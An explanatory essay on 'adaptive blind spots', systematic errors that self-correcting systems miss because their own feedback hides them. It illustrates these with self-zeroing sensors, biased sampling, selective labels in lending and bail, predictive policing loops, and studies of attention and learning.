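# Adaptive blind spots: how a system that adjusts to its environment can miss its own systematic errors

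## What is an adaptive blind spot?

An adaptive blind spot is a systematic error that a self-adjusting system fails to correct because its feedback does not reveal the error. The system's own adjustments created or preserved this gap in the feedback, which distinguishes an adaptive blind spot from ordinary ignorance or a malfunction. Thermostats, people, companies and machine-learning models can all have one.

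### Signal and outcome

An adaptive system repeatedly adjusts its behaviour using feedback from its environment about the results of its actions. Engineers have studied such systems for about seventy years under the name "adaptive control". In *Adaptive Control*, Landau, Lozano and colleagues (2011) describe the field as a set of techniques for automatically adjusting a controller's parameters in real time when the process under control is unknown or keeps changing. Aircraft autopilots were the early motivation, since a fast aircraft meets such a wide range of conditions that one fixed setting may suit only a few of them.

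An early recipe, the "MIT rule" of 1958, fits the loop into one line. As Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, present it, an inner loop runs an ordinary feedback controller while an outer loop changes a parameter θ of that controller at the rate

dθ/dt = −k · e · ∇e

Here e is the tracking error, the difference between the measured output and the reference output. ∇e is how much e responds to a small change in θ, and k sets the speed of adjustment. When e reaches zero, the right-hand side is zero and the adjustment stops.

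The rule depends entirely on e, which is a measurement, so it has no term for anything the measurement leaves out. We therefore need to distinguish the feedback signal, the information a system uses to adjust itself, from the outcome that matters. For example, a school wants its pupils to breathe fresh air, but its ventilation system receives a carbon dioxide reading, and a firm that wants satisfied customers counts complaints. People choose a signal because it usually moves with the outcome, but the two can diverge. Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, describes one way this happens.

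### Random and systematic error

JCGM, the international committee that publishes the standard vocabulary of measurement, divides measurement error into two components. The random component varies unpredictably across repeated measurements, and metrologists generally take its expected value to be zero. The systematic component stays constant or varies predictably.

Averaging repeated measurements reduces random error but not systematic error. Suppose a thermometer reads 2 degrees low and also scatters randomly by about 1 degree. Averaging a hundred readings reduces the scatter in the average to about a tenth of a degree, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. The average is still about 2 degrees low.

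Adding instruments helps only if they err in different directions. Honan, Garvey and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost CO2 Sensors*, placed 23 carbon dioxide sensors side by side in an office and a classroom in Ireland. They had no laboratory instrument for comparison, so they used the median of the 23 as the reference. They kept the sign of each sensor's average deviation to distinguish sensors that read high from those that read low. This procedure can identify a sensor that disagrees with the rest, but not an error that all the sensors share, because a shared error also shifts the median. Honan and colleagues acknowledge this and report no evidence of a strong shared bias, although they could hardly have found any by comparing the sensors only with each other.

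Systematic error can be corrected, but the hard part is discovering it. Once somebody knows about the 2-degree error, they can add 2 to every reading.

### Three conditions and a thermostat

An error is an adaptive blind spot if it meets three conditions:

1. The error is systematic.
2. The feedback signal gives the system no push to correct it.
3. Adaptation itself created or preserved that insensitivity.

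Let θ be the system's setting, E(θ) the true error in the outcome that matters, and S(θ) the error as it appears in the signal. The system adjusts θ until S(θ) is zero, or close enough to satisfy the rule, without using E(θ). Unless E(θ) is zero at the same setting, the system settles with an error in the outcome that running longer won't correct.

Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 °C, but its sensor reads 2 degrees low. Let θ be the temperature at which the heating holds the room. The true error is E(θ) = θ − 20. The sensor reports θ − 2, so the signal is S(θ) = (θ − 2) − 20 = θ − 22, which is zero at 22. The thermostat therefore holds the room at 22 while reading 20. The loop otherwise works properly, and if someone opens a window, the heating will bring the room back to 22.

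This error meets the first two conditions but not the third, so the thermostat's blind spot is built in. The sensor read low when it left the factory, and it would still read low if the heating had never come on.

Now suppose the thermostat has an accurate sensor. Because sensors drift with age, an engineer adds a second loop. Once a week, software shifts the scale so that the past week's average reading counts as 20 degrees, the target. The house is draughty, and the room runs 0.2 degrees below target. At the end of the first week, the software treats this shortfall as sensor drift and adds 0.2 to all later readings. The next week the display averages 19.8 again, but the room now averages 19.6. Each reset adds another 0.2, so after ten resets the display still averages 19.8 and the room averages 17.8.

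Both thermostats fit the formula S = E + c, where c is the offset between the reading and the truth. In the first, c stays at −2. In the second, adaptation changes c, so the true error grows to −2.2 while the signal stays at −0.2. The second thermostat meets all three conditions. It acquired its blind spot by adapting, through a feature meant to keep its readings accurate.

The word "preserved" in the third condition covers errors that adaptation hides but did not cause. If the family in the overheated house gets used to 22 degrees and stops complaining, they remove the only other signal that might have led someone to check the sensor. The factory made the error, but the family's habituation keeps it hidden, so the household and thermostat together have an adaptive blind spot even though the thermostat alone does not. Whether an error qualifies can therefore depend on where one draws the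 boundary of the system.

### A real sensor that resets its own zero

The self-zeroing thermostat is hypothetical, but Senseair, a maker of gas sensors, sells carbon dioxide sensors that correct themselves in a similar way. Their Automatic Baseline Correction function tracks the lowest reading over an eight-day period, compares it with 400 parts per million (ppm), the value it assumes for fresh air, and slowly shifts the zero to close any gap. The reasoning is pretty good, because most buildings empty out at some point in the week and the carbon dioxide level inside then falls nearly to the outdoor level. The company promises at least 15 years without further calibration in normal indoor use.

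Senseair also says the correction fails in a greenhouse or a room occupied around the clock, because the CO2 level never drops to background and the correction has no valid reference. It advises switching the function off in these places and calibrating the sensor every two to three years.

Suppose nobody did, and a room never fell below 726 ppm while the outdoor level was 426 ppm, the 2024 global average that Honan and colleagues cite. The correction would lower the 726 reading to 400, making every reading 326 ppm too low. Honan and colleagues also cite a European limit for classrooms of 550 ppm above the outdoor level. A true level of 1,026 ppm would exceed that limit, at 600 ppm above outdoors, but the sensor would show 700 ppm, only 300 above its assumed baseline. The function would not detect the error because it checks only the weekly minimum, which would read exactly 400 ppm.

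A milder worry is that the outdoor level might be 450 ppm rather than 400. Senseair fairly replies that ventilation control depends on the difference between the baseline and the occupied period, so a constant offset cancels out. This works as long as the room's air returns to the outdoor level at some point. What counts as an error also depends on the outcome someone cares about. An offset of 50 ppm matters to a person who wants to know the concentration, but it doesn't affect a fan that responds to the rise. In the room that never empties, subtraction doesn't help because the baseline already includes people's breath.

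### "Adaptive" means adjusting

In biology, "adaptive" implies a benefit. Annaswamy and Fradkov quote a definition of adaptation as "an advantageous conformation of an organism to changes in its environment". Engineers borrowed the word in 1957 for a control system that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. Improvement here can only mean improvement in whatever the system measures. An adaptive blind spot is adaptive in this engineering sense, in that the system adjusts but may or may not be better off.

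A separate question is whether a false belief can itself benefit its holder. McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The evolution of misbelief*, asked whether evolution had favoured any false beliefs because of such benefits. Of the candidates they surveyed, they accepted only positive illusions, such as an inflated view of one's own abilities. Their reply to commentators, *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief* (2009), reports that some doubted there was convincing evidence for any such beliefs, while others found them obvious and widespread.

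### Things that are easy to mistake for one

The simplest kind of error comes from a lack of information. A thermostat that learns how long a house takes to warm up starts with a wrong estimate, but feedback from each cold morning improves it.

Overfitting comes closer to an adaptive blind spot because adaptation causes it. A model overfits when it fits the accidents of its training data along with the real pattern, so its training error is low but it performs poorly on new cases. These errors depend on the particular sample the model was trained on, and a fresh sample from the same source usually exposes them. An adaptive blind spot, however, can survive any amount of fresh data that arrives through the same signal. For example, ten thousand new readings from the self-zeroing thermostat would all look fine.

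The term "blind spot" comes from the eye, where a patch of retina has no receptors and the brain fills the gap from the surroundings. In *Humans treat unreliable filled-in percepts as more real than veridical ones*, Ehinger, Häusser and colleagues (2017) tested how far people trust what the brain fills in. They showed 24 people two striped patches, one partly in the blind spot, and asked which had continuous stripes with no small crosswise inset. Only the patch in the blind spot could be hiding an inset, so when both looked continuous, the sensible choice was the other one. Participants instead favoured the filled-in patch by about 15%. In a later experiment, a new group had to pick the patch with an inset, and the preference reversed, so people were not simply drawn to one location. People evidently don't sense that part of their input is missing. But this blind spot is built into the eye's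 anatomy, just as the first thermostat's offset was built in at the factory.

The retina's blood vessels are a better match. They lie in front of the receptors and cast shadows on them, but people do not normally see these shadows because they stay fixed on the retina (Spitschan, Aguirre and Brainard, 2015, *Selective Stimulation of Penumbral Cones Reveals Perception in the Shadow*). An image held still on the retina fades within seconds, and the surrounding colour or texture replaces it. *A new taxonomy for perceptual filling-in* suggests that this fading may be a mechanism for keeping the vessels out of view. If so, the visual system has adapted to remove a constant distortion of its own input, presumably to our benefit. In 1819 the physiologist Johann Purkinje made the vessels visible by moving a candle across the visual field, which shifted their shadows onto neighbouring receptors, and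 they appeared as a branching tree.

The philosopher Roy Sorensen's "blindspots" come from logic. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, a blindspot is a consistent proposition that a particular person cannot reach at a particular time by particular means. Dodd (2015), in *Hope, knowledge, and blindspots*, gives the example "It is raining and Bob does not know that it is raining." If Bob knew this, he would know both halves. Knowing the first half means he knows that it is raining. But he can only know the second half if it is true, so he also does not know that it is raining, which is a contradiction. Bob's neighbour can know the sentence, but no better instrument would let Bob know it, whereas a second thermometer would expose the error in either thermostat.

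In machine learning, "blind spot" already has a technical meaning. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) use it for situations where a system trained by trial and error makes unexpected mistakes because its training environment does not match the real world. Their example is a driving simulator with no emergency vehicles. A car trained in it will drive past an ambulance instead of pulling over, and if its internal description of the road does not distinguish ambulances from ordinary cars, no amount of practice in the simulator will fix the mistake. The simulator's designers left this gap, so it need not be an adaptive blind spot.

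The blind spot can become adaptive once the car starts learning on real roads. MIT CSAIL's *Identifying artificial intelligence "blind spots"*, an account of the same research, describes a car that behaves acceptably near large vehicles nine times out of ten. A majority vote over the feedback would label the situation safe, even though the system had received corrections. Ramakrishnan warned that such a system would eventually learn to predict that every situation is safe, because unacceptable actions are so much rarer than acceptable ones. The researchers instead used a statistical method that can flag a situation as a blind spot even when most of its labels are good.

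Psychologists also use the term "bias blind spot" for people's tendency to notice biases in others that they miss in themselves. A World Economic Forum article (2015) attributes this to people judging others by their behaviour but themselves by introspection.

"Adaptive blind spot" is not an established term, but related work appears in several fields under other names. For instance, Tech Policy Press' *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* proposes "epistemic drift" for a model that passes standard validation while its outputs move steadily away from the truth. A system can develop an adaptive blind spot in six main ways: it gets feedback only on the options it chose, its assumptions exclude the truth, it ignores data that seem irrelevant, its standard of normal shifts along with a fault, its predictions change the outcomes they are tested against, or repeated corrections remove only the errors somebody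 can detect.

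## Why does more experience not always correct a false belief?

Experience corrects a false belief only if it includes the cases the belief is wrong about, and the belief often determines which cases a learner encounters. Someone who thinks a restaurant is bad stops eating there, so they never learn whether they caught it on a bad night. More dinners at other restaurants give them no evidence about this one. Censored feedback, which arrives only for the options a learner chose, can mislead even a learner who interprets everything they see correctly.

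### The hot stove effect

In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) called the resulting bias the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and afterwards avoided cold ones too.

Suppose a Thai and a Greek restaurant are equally good, and a diner has a lucky first meal at the Thai one and an unlucky first meal at the Greek one. The diner goes back to the Thai restaurant, has some ordinary meals, and lowers their opinion to about the right level. They don't go back to the Greek restaurant, so their opinion of it stays too low. Both first impressions were wrong by the same amount, but the diner corrected only the overestimate.

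Across many diners and restaurants, the errors that persist are mostly underestimates, so the error is systematic. Nothing prompts the diner to correct it, and the diner's own adjustment stopped the feedback. The error therefore meets all three conditions for an adaptive blind spot.

Denrell and March argue that repeating what worked biases learning against risky or new options. A learner who neither dislikes risk nor resists change would still end up looking cautious, though people usually explain such caution by one of those traits.

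### A worked example

*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that sampling an option less often is enough to produce the bias, even if the learner never abandons it. For instance, a firm that prefers graduates of one university may still hire a few from another when its preferred candidates turn down its offers.

In his main example, an option pays amounts drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner doesn't know the mean and estimates it like this:

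1. Take two samples and average them.
2. If the average is positive, take ten more samples. If it is negative, take only one more.
3. Average all the samples.

Each new sample is an unbiased reading of the true mean, and the learner gives every sample equal weight. Still, the expected final average is −0.141 rather than 0, and Denrell reports that 58.7% of learners finish below zero. (An exact calculation gives 58.5%, so his figure probably comes from a simulation.)

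Suppose one learner's first two samples average +1, so they sum to 2. Ten more samples add nothing on average, so the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. Another learner's first two samples average −1, so they sum to −2, and this learner takes only one more sample. The expected final average is then −2/3. On average, further sampling removes most of the first learner's error but only a third of the second's. The two starts are equally likely, and their expected results average −0.25. The first two samples' average typically lies closer to zero than 1, with a mean distance of 0.564, so the expected final average across all learners is 0.564 × −0.25, or about −0.141.

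The general formula uses k for the number of first samples and σ for the standard deviation. The learner takes h more samples if the first average is above a cut-off c, and l more if it isn't:

E[final average] = −[σ√k (h − l)] / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)] × e^(−c²k/2σ²)

The example has k = 2, h = 10, l = 1, c = 0 and σ = 1. The bias disappears if h = l, and it turns positive if the learner takes more samples after a bad start than after a good one. With c = 0 it grows in proportion to σ, which fits Denrell and March's point about risky options. It shrinks when the learner begins with more evidence, and would be only −0.052 with ten first samples instead of two, so the bias is stronger for an unfamiliar option than for a familiar one.

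Denrell proves that the bias has the same direction for any payoff distribution, as long as a higher first average always leads to a larger second sample. Let n be the size of the second sample and w = k/(k + n) the weight of the first average in the final one. The proof comes down to

E[final average] = true mean + Cov(first average, w)

A good start leads to a large n and therefore a small w, so the covariance is negative. Learners who give more weight to recent payoffs have the same bias.

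Perhaps the learner errs by trusting an average of three samples as much as an average of twelve. A Bayesian learner avoids this by starting with a probability distribution over the possible means, called a prior, and updating it by the rules of probability. Denrell finds that Bayesian beliefs are unbiased on average across learners. If the possible means average zero, the final beliefs do too, because a rational learner who expected to become more pessimistic would already have lowered its estimate.

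Most Bayesian learners nevertheless end up with a negative estimate. In Denrell's example, where the possible means and the payoff noise both have a variance of 1, 53.4% of learners do so, although they all know that only half the means are negative. These pessimists stopped sampling early, so they have little evidence and their estimates are only slightly negative. The optimists are fewer, but they have more evidence and their estimates are further from zero, so the average estimate is still zero.

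Denrell describes this as most learners underestimating the option. That is true relative to the average of the prior. But when payoffs are normally distributed, a Bayesian learner with the right prior is as likely to overestimate as to underestimate the true mean of the option they sampled. The right prior therefore protects against the systematic error, but real learners rarely know what the right prior is.

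### When sampling stops

The bias fades if sampling continues. The unlucky learner who started at −1 and keeps taking single samples has an expected average of −2/20, or −0.1, after 18 more samples. But if learners give up completely after a bad start (l = 0), the formula gives −0.235, and about 68% of all learners finish below zero no matter how long they wait.

Language-model agents have shown this kind of early commitment. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had an agent hand arithmetic questions to one of two other agents for 50 rounds. One answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%, and the choosing agent saw the record of past results. Over 30 runs per model, GPT-4, GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-7B tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds, often the worse one, and stay with it. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI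 Dyads* (2026) found similar rigidity in DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1. At their strictest settings, these models switched after only 3% to 9% of losses. Newer models may do better.

A sensible-looking rule can produce the same result. Suppose an agent tries each peer once and then always picks the one with the higher observed success rate. There is a 20% chance (0.4 × 0.5) that the better peer fails its trial while the worse one succeeds. The agent then never tries the better peer again, because that peer's observed rate is zero and the worse peer's stays above zero. After a thousand rounds, the agent's estimate for the worse peer is very accurate, but its estimate for the better peer is still zero.

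### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

Censored feedback can also make a poor judge confident. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) describe a waiter in a busy restaurant who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well and gives them better service. They do tip better, which he takes as confirmation, though the good service may have produced the tips. To find out, he would have to serve some promising customers badly and some unpromising ones well, which would lose him tips if his judgment is good.

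Einhorn and Hogarth modelled the general problem in 1978. An employer normally can't observe how rejected applicants would have performed, so they assess their own judgment by the people they hired. Suppose 80% of applicants could do the job. An employer who hires by coin toss will see about 80% of hires succeed, and may well conclude that they are good at choosing applicants. In the model, people could become and remain overconfident in poor judgment under a wide range of conditions.

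Game theorists have studied false beliefs that survive because nobody acts in a way that would test them. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Levine and Fudenberg (1993) define a self-confirming equilibrium as one in which each player's strategy is a best response to their beliefs about the other players, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in actual play. Players' beliefs about situations that never arise in play can be false.

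For example, suppose an employee thinks her manager would refuse her a raise and resent the request, so she never asks. The manager would actually agree. Her silence is a best response to her belief, and each working day goes as she expects, so the situation can last her whole career. In a Nash equilibrium, the more familiar concept, she would have to be right about the manager's reply, and she would ask. Her false belief doesn't weaken over time, unlike the bias in Denrell's example, because she gets no samples at all.

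Fudenberg and Kamada (2015) point out that the concept is limited because it places no restrictions on what players believe at the start. Real players often know something about each other's interests and can use it to predict moves they have never seen. If the employee knows that replacing her would cost more than the raise, she can guess the manager's answer without asking.

### Selective labels in lending and bail

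Machine-learning researchers call their version of this the selective labels problem. A label is the outcome a model learns to predict, such as whether a borrower defaults. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a decision-maker whose model turns an applicant's recorded details, X, into a score. The decision-maker accepts applicants whose score reaches a threshold, and it observes the outcome, Y, only for those it accepts.

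Suppose a lender accepts anyone whose estimated risk of default is below 10%, and its model is wrong about two groups. It estimates the risk at 5% for taxi drivers, when the true risk is 30%, and at 30% for florists, when the true risk is 5%. The lender lends to the taxi drivers, loses money and corrects the estimate. It turns the florists away, so its training data never includes the repayments that would correct its estimate for them. The model will also do well in a test on past loans, because none of them went to florists.

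Bail decisions create the same gap. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that past decisions hide the outcomes that risk-assessment tools are meant to predict. Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have come to court if released.

Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss their court date. The 30 detained defendants might all have appeared, or none might have. If the judge had released everyone, anywhere from 14% to 44% could therefore have missed court. Records of ten thousand defendants with the same proportions would leave the same range.

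We can narrow the range by assuming that detained defendants resemble released defendants with similar files. But the judge may have noticed something in court that isn't in the file. For this situation, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a range rather than a single answer. A single answer requires assuming that release is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same recorded details, and that people with any given details have a real chance of release. The lender violates the second assumption by rejecting every florist.

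The problem is particularly serious in medicine, where treatment decisions after a cardiac arrest can mean that nobody ever observes whether a patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses standard measures of accuracy for patients whose outcome is certain. For the rest, it compares a model's predictions with experts' guesses about what would have happened. This is better than leaving those patients out, but the guesses are imperfect. Where it is possible to collect more outcomes, *Hidden Tails* (2026) gives a way to calculate which ones would reduce the uncertainty most for their cost.

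### Patrols that produce their own data

Predictive policing is the best-known case of a system that selects its own training data. In the 2010s, police in Los Angeles and other American cities used PredPol, a program that adapted its mathematics from models of earthquake aftershocks, on the theory that one crime makes another nearby more likely. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) relays a good explanation of why the method suits earthquakes better. Seismographs are everywhere, so they detect an earthquake wherever it happens, whereas police officers discover crime where they patrol.

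In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled police patrols with an urn of red and black balls. Red balls represent recorded crime in area A, and black balls recorded crime in area B. Each day, the colour of a ball drawn at random determines where the only officer goes. If the officer finds a crime, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. Otherwise it goes back alone. The share of red balls is therefore both the estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that A gets the next patrol.

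If the two areas have equal crime rates, the urn's share of red balls settles at a random level rather than at half. That level depends on the starting balls and the luck of the early draws. If the rates differ even slightly, say 10% in A and 11% in B, essentially every patrol eventually goes to B. Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with data from Oakland, comparing the two areas with the most recorded incidents. The busier one should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share rose to 100%. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the distortion but did not remove it.

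The urn goes wrong because it counts crimes without adjusting for how often police visit each area. Ensign and colleagues correct this by discarding discovered crimes in proportion to those visits. If officers go to A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, the system discards 90% of the crimes they find in A and 10% of those they find in B. With this change, the simulated urn converged to the right proportions, and PredPol's predictions fluctuated around them.

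The remedy assumes that discovered and reported crimes track the true crime rate, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that it might fail if they don't. It also requires some patrols in both areas, because reweighting can't account for crimes in a place that officers never visit.

Later evidence, some of it from real policing rather than a model, is more mixed than the urn suggests. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) discuss a 2018 randomised trial in which the racial makeup of arrests did not differ significantly between days when an algorithm chose the hot spots and days when human analysts did. However, the analysts may have shared the algorithm's biases, and the trial did not examine where patrols would concentrate after long use of the algorithm.

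Semsar and colleagues then simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. They compared PredPol with two versions of ordinary hot-spots policing, which uses simpler statistics to send officers where past crime was high. The ordinary methods had feedback problems too. PredPol was the most accurate method in 87.5% of scenarios and usually the fairest on average, but inequality between neighbourhoods grew under PredPol in every scenario.

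PredPol shifted its focus toward Black neighbourhoods when it used records of aggravated assault, but mostly toward White ones when it used records of all crimes. The bias also rose and fell as reported crime moved around the city, instead of growing steadily as it does in the urn. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) concludes that feedback loops can perpetuate, reinforce or even reduce bias. The feedback problem seems real, but I would not expect an actual city to end up with every patrol in one place.

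### What exploration costs, and who pays

A system can collect missing data by exploring, which means trying an option that looks worse in order to learn about it. One common method, the upper confidence bound, adds a bonus to each option's estimated value, with a larger bonus for options with less data. This makes the system more likely to retry a barely tested option, whose bonus then shrinks as results come in. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, this rule mostly led to choosing the better peer. Simply prompting language models to balance exploring with using what they had learned often worked worse than choosing peers at random.

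In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested this remedy with job applications to a Fortune 500 firm. They compared the firm's recruiters with two algorithms. The standard algorithm selected the applicants it rated most likely to be hired, while the exploring algorithm also gave a bonus to applicants whose chances were more uncertain.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black and Hispanic share of interviewees | Interviewees eventually hired |
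|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

The standard algorithm kept updating on the results of its own choices, but it did not give priority to applicants it had little data on. The algorithm that did give them priority, in order to explore, had a hiring rate five percentage points lower and still did far better than the recruiters.

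These hiring rates are estimates, because Li and colleagues also faced the selective labels problem. They inferred how applicants who were not interviewed would have fared from the outcomes of similar applicants who were. This is reasonable because the recruiters saw little beyond the résumés. As a check, they used the firm's random assignment of applicants to lenient and strict screeners, and the results again favoured the exploring algorithm over human choices.

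Exploring more can lead to much larger losses when an option really is bad. Denrell and March found that slower or less precise adaptation makes people less likely to reject good options hastily, but more likely to persist with poor ones. In Denrell's example, a learner who always took ten more samples would have no bias. But if the option's true mean were −1, the learner would lose 10 on average over those ten samples, compared with 1 for a single sample.

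The lender could limit this cost by making 20 loans to randomly chosen florists. If their true default rate is 5%, about one will default. With a true rate of 30%, the chance of one or fewer defaults would be below 1%, so the lender would have good reason to revise its estimate. If the model's 30% estimate is right, about six will default, and the lender will have paid to confirm it.

The waiter takes the risk of his own experiment and benefits from what he learns, but often one person takes the risk and another benefits. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, 2018) treats exploration as a burden that a system's future users impose on its current ones. A florist who defaults on an exploratory loan is left with the debt, while later florists may benefit from the data. If a judge released a defendant just to learn what would happen, someone else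 could become the victim of a new crime.

Not exploring also harms people, such as florists who would have repaid a loan and defendants who sit in jail though they would have come to court. These people are much harder to identify because nobody observes what they would have done. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) studies how to share the burden of exploration between groups, and other researchers have considered paying people to explore.

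Deliberate exploration is sometimes unnecessary. Raghavan examines conditions under which users differ enough that choosing the best-looking option for each one already produces varied data. This doesn't help the lender, because rejection looks like the best choice for every florist. Exploration also doesn't help a learner who already has the relevant data but overlooks it.

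## How can a learner overlook an error that its own data reveal?

A learner can have all the data it needs to correct a false belief and still keep the belief. It may ignore the relevant part of the data, or its assumptions may lead it to a wrong explanation that fits the data. This differs from censored feedback, where the learner never receives the data.

### Seaweed farmers and the size of their pods

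Some of the best evidence comes from Nusa Penida in Indonesia, where farmers tie pieces of seaweed, called pods, to lines in shallow water and harvest them 35 to 40 days later. In *Learning Through Noticing*, Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014) surveyed 489 of these farmers, who had grown seaweed for 18 years on average. Nearly all could say how far apart they set their lines, but 86% could not say how big their pods were, and 87% would not guess the best size.

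The researchers then ran trials on the plots of 117 farmers. Sixty-five of the farmers cut their pods as usual, and the team sorted the pods into small, medium and large before planting them on separate lines. On the other 52 farmers' plots, the team planted pods of set weights, mostly between 90 and 210 grams, and also compared two spacings. The farmers watched or helped with the planting, weighing and harvesting.

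Pods had averaged about 106 grams before the trial, but no single weight was best for everyone. In the sorted group, about half the farmers did best with their largest pods and about 30% with their smallest. Hanna and colleagues estimated that the median farmer in this group could earn 7% more by always using the best of the sizes they already cut. In the other group, which tried a wider range, the estimated median gain was 38%. Both figures are predictions from the trial yields and past prices, and nobody measured the farmers' later incomes. The best spacing, by contrast, was 15 centimetres for 80% of farmers, and most of them already used it.

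Taking part in the trial did not significantly change the size of the pods farmers cut afterwards. The team then gave each farmer a table showing the returns on their own plot by pod size, and talked it through with them. About two months later, pod sizes had risen by about 7 grams relative to a control group, and the share of farmers who reported changing a technique had risen by about 16 percentage points.

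The 7-gram effect is fairly weak evidence by itself. It is significant only at the 10% level, and pods shrank in both groups over the study, so the pods of farmers who got summaries only shrank less. But the average combines farmers who learned that they should cut larger pods with farmers who learned the opposite, which hides some of the response. The change in the effect from before the summary to after it is statistically stronger (p = 0.003 in the main analysis).

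The farmers could probably see the differences in size, because a single farmer's pods typically varied by 39 grams, over a third of the average weight, and people can detect a 2% difference in weight by hand. The farmers may have been waiting for a summary they knew was coming, but a farmer who thought pod size mattered would still have gained by looking sooner.

Hanna and colleagues explain the farmers' behaviour by the effort that attention takes. Suppose a farmer thinks there is a 1% chance that pod size matters, and that getting it right would then raise income by 20%. The expected gain from tracking pod size is 0.2% of income, which may not be worth the effort. If size does matter, the farmer loses the 20% every season and never connects the loss to the pods. In their model, the loss can be arbitrarily large even when attention takes very little effort.

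They also suggest that the farmers may have learned from other crops to watch spacing and ignore the size of what they plant. If so, this earlier learning made them overlook size, and the error is an adaptive blind spot.

### Errors that survive because nobody checks

Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023) turn this idea into a general theory in *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*. People use their current model of the world to decide which information is worth noticing, and they ignore the rest. If the model is false, the information they ignore is often what would refute it.

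To test whether an error will last, the theory compares two probabilities:

P(noticed data | current model) / P(noticed data | alternative model)

This ratio includes only the data the person notices. If it can fall towards zero as those data accumulate, the person will eventually see that the alternative explains them far better, and the error is unstable. Otherwise the error is attentionally stable.

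The main example is a useless cold remedy. Suppose half of all colds clear up quickly with or without the medicine, but a patient is sure that only 10% do so without it. The patient isn't sure how well the medicine works, so they keep track of the colds they treat and correctly learn that half of them clear up quickly. They conclude that the medicine raises the chance of a quick recovery by 40 percentage points. They never keep track of untreated colds because they think they already know how often those clear up quickly.

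The untreated colds would show that the patient is wrong. If 10 out of 20 cleared up quickly, that result would be about 27,000 times more likely under the true rate of 50% than under the 10% the patient assumes. The patient may remember some of those quick recoveries without having worked out how common they were.

A useless baldness cure is much easier to recognize than a useless cold medicine. Its buyer expects to need shampoo before long, but finds they are still buying the cure. Deciding what to buy forces them to notice that their hair hasn't grown back. But a cold always ends, so buying cold medicine never produces a comparable shock.

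An error is more likely to go unnoticed because the learner is certain than because the error is small. In one of the theory's comparisons, the true chance of quick recovery without treatment is one half. A patient who is certain that the chance is zero may never discover the error, because they see no reason to count quick recoveries. Someone unsure whether the chance is one eighth or one quarter is less wrong but has a reason to keep count, and the count will fit neither figure.

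### What experts see

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) used eye tracking to study a similar failure in expert chess players. They set up a position with a familiar way to force checkmate and a shorter, less familiar one. Players who had found the familiar solution said they were looking for a better one, but their gaze kept returning to the squares involved in the familiar one. When the researchers changed the position so that the familiar solution no longer worked, experts could find the shorter one, so it was their first idea, not a lack of skill, that had kept them from finding it.

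A learner can look in the right place and still miss the error. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues cite a study of radiologists who searched lung scans for cancerous nodules. Many of them missed a picture of a gorilla 48 times larger than the average nodule, even when eye tracking showed that they had looked straight at it.

The seaweed farmers' error may have been harder to notice than the errors in the two experiments, even though the farmers had 18 years and each experiment involves only a single image or position. No single harvest looks strange, so the farmers would have had to compare many harvests by pod size, and few people do that without a reason.

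### How people stumble on their mistakes

People sometimes discover an error in their model when data they collected to learn something else contradict it. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues call this incidental learning.

A man who sold bagels set reasonable quantities but persistently charged the wrong prices, even though he was a trained economist. He had to know his sales and profits at the price he charged, so his accounts would have shown a mistake about demand at that price, but not at other prices. The economist Steven Levitt, who studied the business, blamed limited feedback. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues reply that Levitt found the pricing error in the seller's own data, so the seller could have found it too.

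This also explains why models that make too few distinctions tend to outlast models that make too many. Suppose one doctor wrongly believes that a drug may work better for some star signs than others, and another wrongly believes that a patient's age makes no difference. The first doctor compares results by star sign and finds no difference. The second never compares results by age, and so misses a difference that is there in the records. People who are unsure how much a distinction matters will collect evidence that can show it is unnecessary, but they have no reason to check a distinction that their model leaves out.

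A newcomer can help for the same reason, even one who knows less. Suppose a shopkeeper knows that the market is slow. Half of all customers buy at $1, and she believes that only 20% would buy at $2, so she charges $1. In fact 40% would buy at $2, and she would earn more. Her records include some days at $2, but she sees no reason to study them.

A consultant shares the shopkeeper's belief about slow markets but doesn't know whether this market is slow or busy. He expects 20% of customers to buy at $2 in a slow market and 60% in a busy one, so he checks the records to find out which it is. He finds that 40% bought, which fits neither. He discovers the shopkeeper's mistake while trying to learn something she already knew.

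An experiment that Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues cite fits this account. Participants made repeated predictions in a problem where people tend to neglect how common each outcome is to begin with. Those who received key facts in advance were significantly less likely to use feedback to correct this mistake than those who had to learn the facts from experience.

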